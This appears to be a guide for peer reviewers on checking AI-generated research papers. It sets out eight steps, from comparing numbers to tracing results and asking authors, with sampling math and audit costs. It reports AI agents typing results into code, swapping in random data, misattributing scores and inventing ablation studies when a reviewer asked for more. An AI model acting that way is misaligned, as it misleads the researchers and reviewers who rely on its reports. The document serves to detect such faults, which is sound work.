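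Presentation scores varied almost as much as contribution scores, even though a single system wrote all the papers. The published distributions imply standard deviations of about 0.66 for presentation and 0.69 for contribution. So if presentation scores predict little, it isn't because they hardly varied.

A more serious problem is that easy reading could raise the other scores. A reviewer who finds a paper easy to follow may conclude that its method is sound and give it a higher soundness score. Something similar happened in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment, where AI reviewers commented more favourably on the methodology when the wording was confident, even though the method was the same. A low correlation for presentation can't rule out this effect on other scores.

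The FARS reviewers also had the code, the logs and instructions to be suspicious. If polished papers normally pass because reviewers lack evidence or assume good faith, polish should have mattered less here than in an ordinary review. The correlations therefore show that human reviewers can look past good presentation, but not that they usually do so in ordinary reviews.

### Which explanations the evidence separates

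The best-supported explanation is that the evidence of errors is outside the manuscript. It has had the most direct test, in which the same AI judge did much better once it had the logs and code. This explanation accounts for most of the hidden errors at Agents4Science but not for the visible ones that reviewers missed, so at least one other explanation must also be true.

Complex writing has probably become a worse sign of quality, as Kusumegi and colleagues found. But the low scores for AI-assisted papers at ICLR suggest that many reviewers no longer trust it, at least when the AI's style is easy to recognise.

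Reviewers who favour a polished paper may be inferring that its authors were careful, or they may just be responding to how easily it reads. Feld and colleagues' result fits both explanations. To test them, researchers could give reviewers polished and rough versions of the same paper and tell half of the reviewers that an AI wrote it. If those reviewers still preferred the polished version, inference would be an unlikely cause. If they didn't, either explanation could still hold, because people also discount ease of reading when they know where it comes from.

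The FARS study can't separate the effects of access to the artifacts and suspicion, because its reviewers had both. Separating them would require an experiment that varies access, instructions and time independently, using the same papers. Nobody has directly tested how a paper's candour affects reviewers either. That would require two papers with the same flawed experiment, one reporting a success and the other a failure.

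## How to use limited reviewing time on an AI-generated paper

A reviewer with a few hours can't check everything in an AI-generated paper, so the eight steps below start with those that need only the manuscript and a search engine. Most of the others need the authors' artifacts, which may take days to arrive, so it helps to request them (step 3) as soon as the paper comes in.

### Steps 1 and 2: the manuscript

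*1. Comparing the numbers.* Reviewers can list the main results, dataset sizes and numbers of runs, then search the PDF for each and compare the abstract, text, tables and captions. In Sakana AI's workshop paper, a plot in the appendix contradicted the text, so the appendix is worth checking too. This step takes little time, and in most of the AI reviews at Agents4Science that questioned a fabricated claim, the reviewer had noticed a contradiction of this kind.

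The step fails when an AI system repeats the same wrong number everywhere. It can also turn up contradictions that have an innocent explanation. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, 135 in total. Yet some passages mention 105 submissions, and one says GPT-5.6 Sol was the only agent whose papers passed the integrity check, although the results table shows passes for two others. Seven agents would have written 105 papers, and the set-up section names only seven, so these passages are probably left over from an earlier draft. A reviewer should ask about such a mismatch, but it isn't evidence of invented data.

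*2. Look up the references.* Start with the ones the paper depends on, such as the source of its dataset, its main baseline and the closest earlier method. Open each one and check that it supports the sentence that cites it, because AI systems cite irrelevant real papers as well as invented ones. An invented reference shows that nobody checked the bibliography, but it is weak evidence about the experiments.

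A failed search doesn't prove that a work is invented, since translated titles and recent releases are easy to miss.

### Step 3: ask for the artifacts

*3. Requesting specific files.* A reviewer who asks only for "the code" may get a tidy repository with no results in it. It is better to ask for the command that produced each main table, the raw result files, and complete logs that include the discarded runs.

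*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a checklist used at the conference STAI-X 2026 that reviewers elsewhere could borrow. Authors filled in a row for every experimental figure and table in the main text, giving the script, the command, the expected output and running time, and whether outsiders can reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all. If a promised script is missing, the reviewer has a concrete reason to ask for it.

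Authors' directions can also lead a reviewer away from a problem. One STAI-X checklist called for building a table from saved results, and all three audits that used it did so without looking further. An audit of the same paper with a blank checklist traced the numbers to the code that generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's.

Authors often can't or don't share enough for reviewers to check a paper. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set out to audit 188 repositories that automated research agents had produced for the AutoSOTA project. It had to exclude 92 repositories, 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable, ten because there was no source code and three because there was no report. It classed these as unverifiable, not inconsistent, and reviewers should do the same.

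When data are private or an experiment is too expensive to repeat, a reviewer can still ask for the logs or for a demonstration on public or synthetic data. For example, an auditing agent at the MLSys 2026 conference read the authors' training logs for some papers instead of repeating the training. Private data are not a valid reason for missing logs, because an AI system that ran an experiment could have saved a log of it. The review should state which results the reviewer had to take on trust.

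### Steps 4 to 7: the files and the code

*4. Trace the headline results to the result files.* For each one, check that the value is in the files and that it belongs to the method, dataset, measure, and run or average the paper reports.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 211 reported results by hand in a sample of papers from Lee and colleagues' benchmark and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but with a different meaning. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Another gave its own method a score that belonged to the baseline, and a third reported a multiplier of 1.57 that matched only a line recording a time of 1.57 seconds. Checking only whether each value appeared in the files would have missed between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

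Tracing can't expose a result that is wrong in the same way everywhere. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026, not the Dong who studied STAI-X) describes an automatic check that compared reports with their results files and logs. The check flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with those files, but none of the 25 in which the report, results and log all had the same wrong value. An AI auditor that read the same material flagged 23 of those 25.

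*5. Search the code for fixed values and synthetic data.* A results file is only as reliable as the script that wrote it, and the script for submission 220 started from a success rate typed into the code. The faults in this table are from Shen and colleagues' list.

| Fault | What to look for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Typed-in results | Scores from the paper's tables inside a script, or a constant with random noise added | Baseline scores copied from a cited paper |
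| Substitute data | Random data that the script uses when the real dataset fails to load | A demo that produced none of the reported results |
| Unused method | A component that the main script never calls, or a switch left off | An abandoned variant that the paper doesn't mention |
| Different settings | Numbers of training passes, runs or examples that differ from the paper | The command used for the experiment overrides the default settings |

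Searching for words such as "synthetic", "simulated", "placeholder" and "demo" takes minutes, but finding none of them is only mildly reassuring. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, an AI judge found hard-coded results in two of the 135 papers and a mismatch between paper and code in 90. Many mismatches were small, such as 400 training passes in the paper and 320 in the log. It is therefore also worth comparing the function that implements the paper's main idea with the equation. A reviewer who did this could have discovered that Sakana AI's paper penalised the wrong quantity.

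*6. Check for overlap between training and test data.* Count how many test examples also appear in the training set. If a script generates the data, compare the number of possible examples with the number drawn. That arithmetic was enough to show the overlap in Sakana AI's paper. Then check whether the paper used test scores to choose settings or saved models. The judge in Lee and colleagues' benchmark reported that 23 of the 135 papers had used held-out data during development.

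Counting exact duplicates misses near-duplicates, such as two photographs of the same patient or two frames from the same video. It also can't show whether a language model's original training data included the test questions.

*7. Reviewers can rerun something small.* The best candidate is usually the script that computes the main table's score from saved predictions, or else the smallest complete experiment. Because the code comes from a stranger, it is safer to run it on an isolated machine. Fixing a file path is fine, but changing the method would make the result useless as a check.

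A script may reproduce a table perfectly because it only prints saved numbers. To check, a reviewer can delete half of the test examples or shuffle the correct answers, then rerun the script. If the score stays exactly the same, the script probably isn't calculating it from the data.

A failed run is often weak evidence of a problem with the paper. At STAI-X, 85 of 133 checks failed to produce fresh results, but the AI auditor flagged only 17 of these as something for the authors to fix. Most of the others ran into limits on time or resources. Of the 48 checks that did run, three produced output that was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

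### Step 8: ask before accusing

*8. Reviewers should ask the authors about each suspicion before acting on it.* They should give the number, file and line, and ask a question with a factual answer, such as "Which run produced the 85.5% in the main table?" They lose little by asking this way if the suspicion is wrong.

Such suspicions are sometimes wrong. Dong and colleagues recount that organisers of a project to reproduce ICML 2026 papers withdrew a claim that one paper's result was incorrect, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. At STAI-X, an AI auditor reported that a calculation was missing, but a human reviewer found it elsewhere in the code.

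Reviewers should also check the authors' reply, especially if an AI system wrote it. Jr. AI Scientist often made up ablation studies when an AI reviewer asked for more of them. If the authors answer with a new experiment, the reviewer should apply steps 4 and 5 to it, as with any other result. If they can't explain a serious mismatch, the reviewer should take it to the area chair with the evidence.

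### How many claims to trace

Beyond the headline results, a reviewer can trace a random sample of the other numbers. Suppose a share *p* of a paper's claims is wrong and the reviewer checks *k* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one error is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Share of claims that are wrong | Chance with 5 checks | Chance with 10 checks | Checks for a 90% chance |
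|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 114 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 45 |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 11 |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 7 |

Fewer checks are enough in a short paper, because the reviewer never checks the same claim twice. If two of a paper's 40 numbers are wrong, *p* is 5%, and 27 checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. A long paper with the same *p* would need about 45.

The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every wrong number they check. If a reviewer just searches the files for each value instead of carefully tracing it, and so notices about one error in ten, the effective *p* falls from 20% to 2%, and the chance of catching at least one error in five checks drops from 67% to 10%.

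A reviewer who finds no errors in ten random checks still can't rule out a true error rate as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). After five checks, the limit is 45%.

Reviewers pick headline claims because the paper's conclusion depends on them, and should trace all of them if there are only a few. Random checks are a poor way to test a particular claim. In a paper with 71 numerical claims, the average at Agents4Science, five random checks have only a 7% chance of including any given one.

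Headline claims are a poor guide to the rest of a paper, because an AI system may report them more carefully. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a possible example. The benchmark's AI judge checked only two or three numbers per paper, and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well on these as GPT-5.6 Sol. But when an automatic checker examined all the numbers, it confirmed the source of 63% of Sol's and only 14% of Opus 5.5's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers more carefully, because the checker also misses many numbers that do have a source.

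A reviewer might trace the three or four headline results, then five to ten numbers drawn at random from the whole paper, including the ablation studies and the appendix. Drawing all the random numbers from one table would be a mistake, since a bug may have corrupted only that table.

### Choosing a value for *p*

Lee and colleagues found that 114 of the 135 papers (84%) failed the integrity check, but that percentage isn't a value for *p*, because a paper failed if it fell short on any one of about 18 checks. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of its checks, yet four of its 15 papers failed, which is roughly the number expected by chance at that pass rate.

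The share of individual checks that failed is closer to the quantity used in the formula. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' reanalysis, 469 of 2,376 checks failed, or 20% overall. The rate varied widely between agents and between kinds of check.

| Papers written by | Paper–code alignment checks failed | Number-tracing checks failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28% | 14% |
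| Six other agents | 56–84% | 39–58% |
| All nine | 52% | 38% |

A *p* of 20% to 30% is therefore reasonable when the reviewer doesn't know which system wrote the paper, and 5% or less is reasonable for the best current system. Errors may be concentrated in some papers, in which case using an average *p* overstates the chance of finding an error. If half of all papers have no errors and the other half have 40% of their claims wrong, *p* averages 20%, but five checks on a random paper find an error only 46% of the time.

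When *p* is very low, random tracing is a poor use of time. FabScore found that 0.4% of the claims in FARS papers were contradicted by their artifacts. At that rate, a reviewer would need 575 checks to have a 90% chance of finding one, and would do better to ask whether the experiments could support the conclusion.

About half of the repositories in the AutoSOTA study couldn't be audited, and no value of *k* helps with those.

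These error rates come largely from AI judges. GPT-6 Astra graded every paper in the benchmark, including its own. Lee and colleagues also asked scientists to assess the goals, weaknesses and quality of some of the papers, but not specifically their integrity. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers, it passed 12 on integrity, while Astra had passed six. Claude also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents the most reliable, so Astra's favourable ratings of them are probably not just due to bias towards its own vendor.

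The best human evidence comes from the numbers checked by hand. When the results are weighted to represent all the numbers in the sampled papers, roughly a quarter to a third lacked proper support. Both people who labelled the numbers were on the research team, but they worked without seeing the automatic checker's verdicts.

### What an audit with author replies cost

STAI-X tried a version of this procedure on its 36 accepted papers. An AI agent checked all 133 experimental figures and tables, spending at most 30 minutes on each. Human reviewers then decided which problems to send to the authors, who could reply or revise their files before the agent checked again. An unresolved problem would have kept a paper out of the proceedings.

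The audit raised 20 issues in ten papers. Fourteen involved missing code, nine of them in a single paper. All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed every issue, though sometimes without anyone having reproduced the result. For six issues, the agent recommended closure after confirming only that the missing code was now there.

Dong and colleagues don't describe the papers as AI-generated, so their results are a better guide to how much time and computing an audit takes than to what it would find in AI-generated work. The second round took a median of 22 minutes per paper and used an average of about 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Repeats of the first round on the same ten papers took a median of 40 minutes. These figures exclude the time that authors and human reviewers spent, which may well be the greater burden.

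The agent was also inconsistent. In three runs on the same 39 figures and tables, it flagged 22, 25 and 21 of them as needing action from the authors. With blank checklists, it flagged 28, 29 and 27, so it made fewer requests when the checklists showed what the authors had promised and what they had said they couldn't provide.

### When automated audits flag correct code

A reviewer may want to hand steps 4 to 7 to an AI auditor. The main risk is false alarms. To measure them, Dong had an AI auditor read previously tested programs eight times each, and counted a program as flagged if any reading found a serious fault.

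| Programs | Faulty ones flagged | Correct ones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General code | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Scientific code, whole problem given as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, only the relevant step given as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% |

The AI auditor flagged over two thirds of the correct scientific programs when its instructions opened with the whole research problem. It sometimes objected that a program written for one step didn't solve the whole problem. Naming the step as the task nearly halved the false alarms, but the auditor then missed more real faults. Reviewers who use an AI auditor should therefore tell it exactly what each script is meant to do.

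Even with the better instructions, most flags could be wrong. If one program in five is faulty, these rates imply that about 34% of flagged programs have a real fault. With a single reading, the figure rises to about 44%, because each extra reading adds false alarms as well as real finds. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since some programs that passed the tests may have faults the tests missed.

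Automatic number tracing has a similar problem. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it confirmed. But people could trace 57% to 72% of the numbers it failed to confirm, so treating those as false would usually have been wrong. An AI model given the same evidence confirmed nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also confirmed 19 of the 47 numbers that belonged to a different result. The checker and the model were right about 51 of the 52 numbers they both confirmed. A reviewer could accept the numbers that both confirm and trace the rest by hand.

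### Reviewing the code first

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) proposes a more drastic change, in which authors would submit their code, data and a short list of claims instead of a manuscript. For each claim, they would name the script that tests it, the measure and the baselines. An AI system run by the conference would carry out the experiments, inspect the code and write the summary that reviewers read. Authors could correct the code or the list of claims, but couldn't edit the summary.

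In an invented example, a paper on a method for scheduling network traffic makes three claims. The conference's system confirms that the method reduces delays, but only on synthetic traffic. It finds partial support for the claim that the method maintains throughput when the network loses data, because one baseline crashed in the hardest test. It marks the claim that the method works on real 5G networks as unsupported, since the authors submitted no such experiment.

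Under this system, authors could no longer gain from polished writing, and reviewers would see which claims lack support before reading a persuasive account of them. But no conference has tested the proposal. If the AI system wrongly flagged correct code, the mistake would appear in the document every reviewer reads, so Chen leaves the final decision to people and gives authors a chance to respond. For expensive experiments, the conference might run only a reduced version and repeat a sample in full. Experiments on data that authors can't share would remain hard to check.

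Reviewers can list a paper's main claims, write down the script and result file behind each, and mark each claim as supported, partly supported or unsupported. They will also need a label for claims they couldn't check, because these files are often unavailable.
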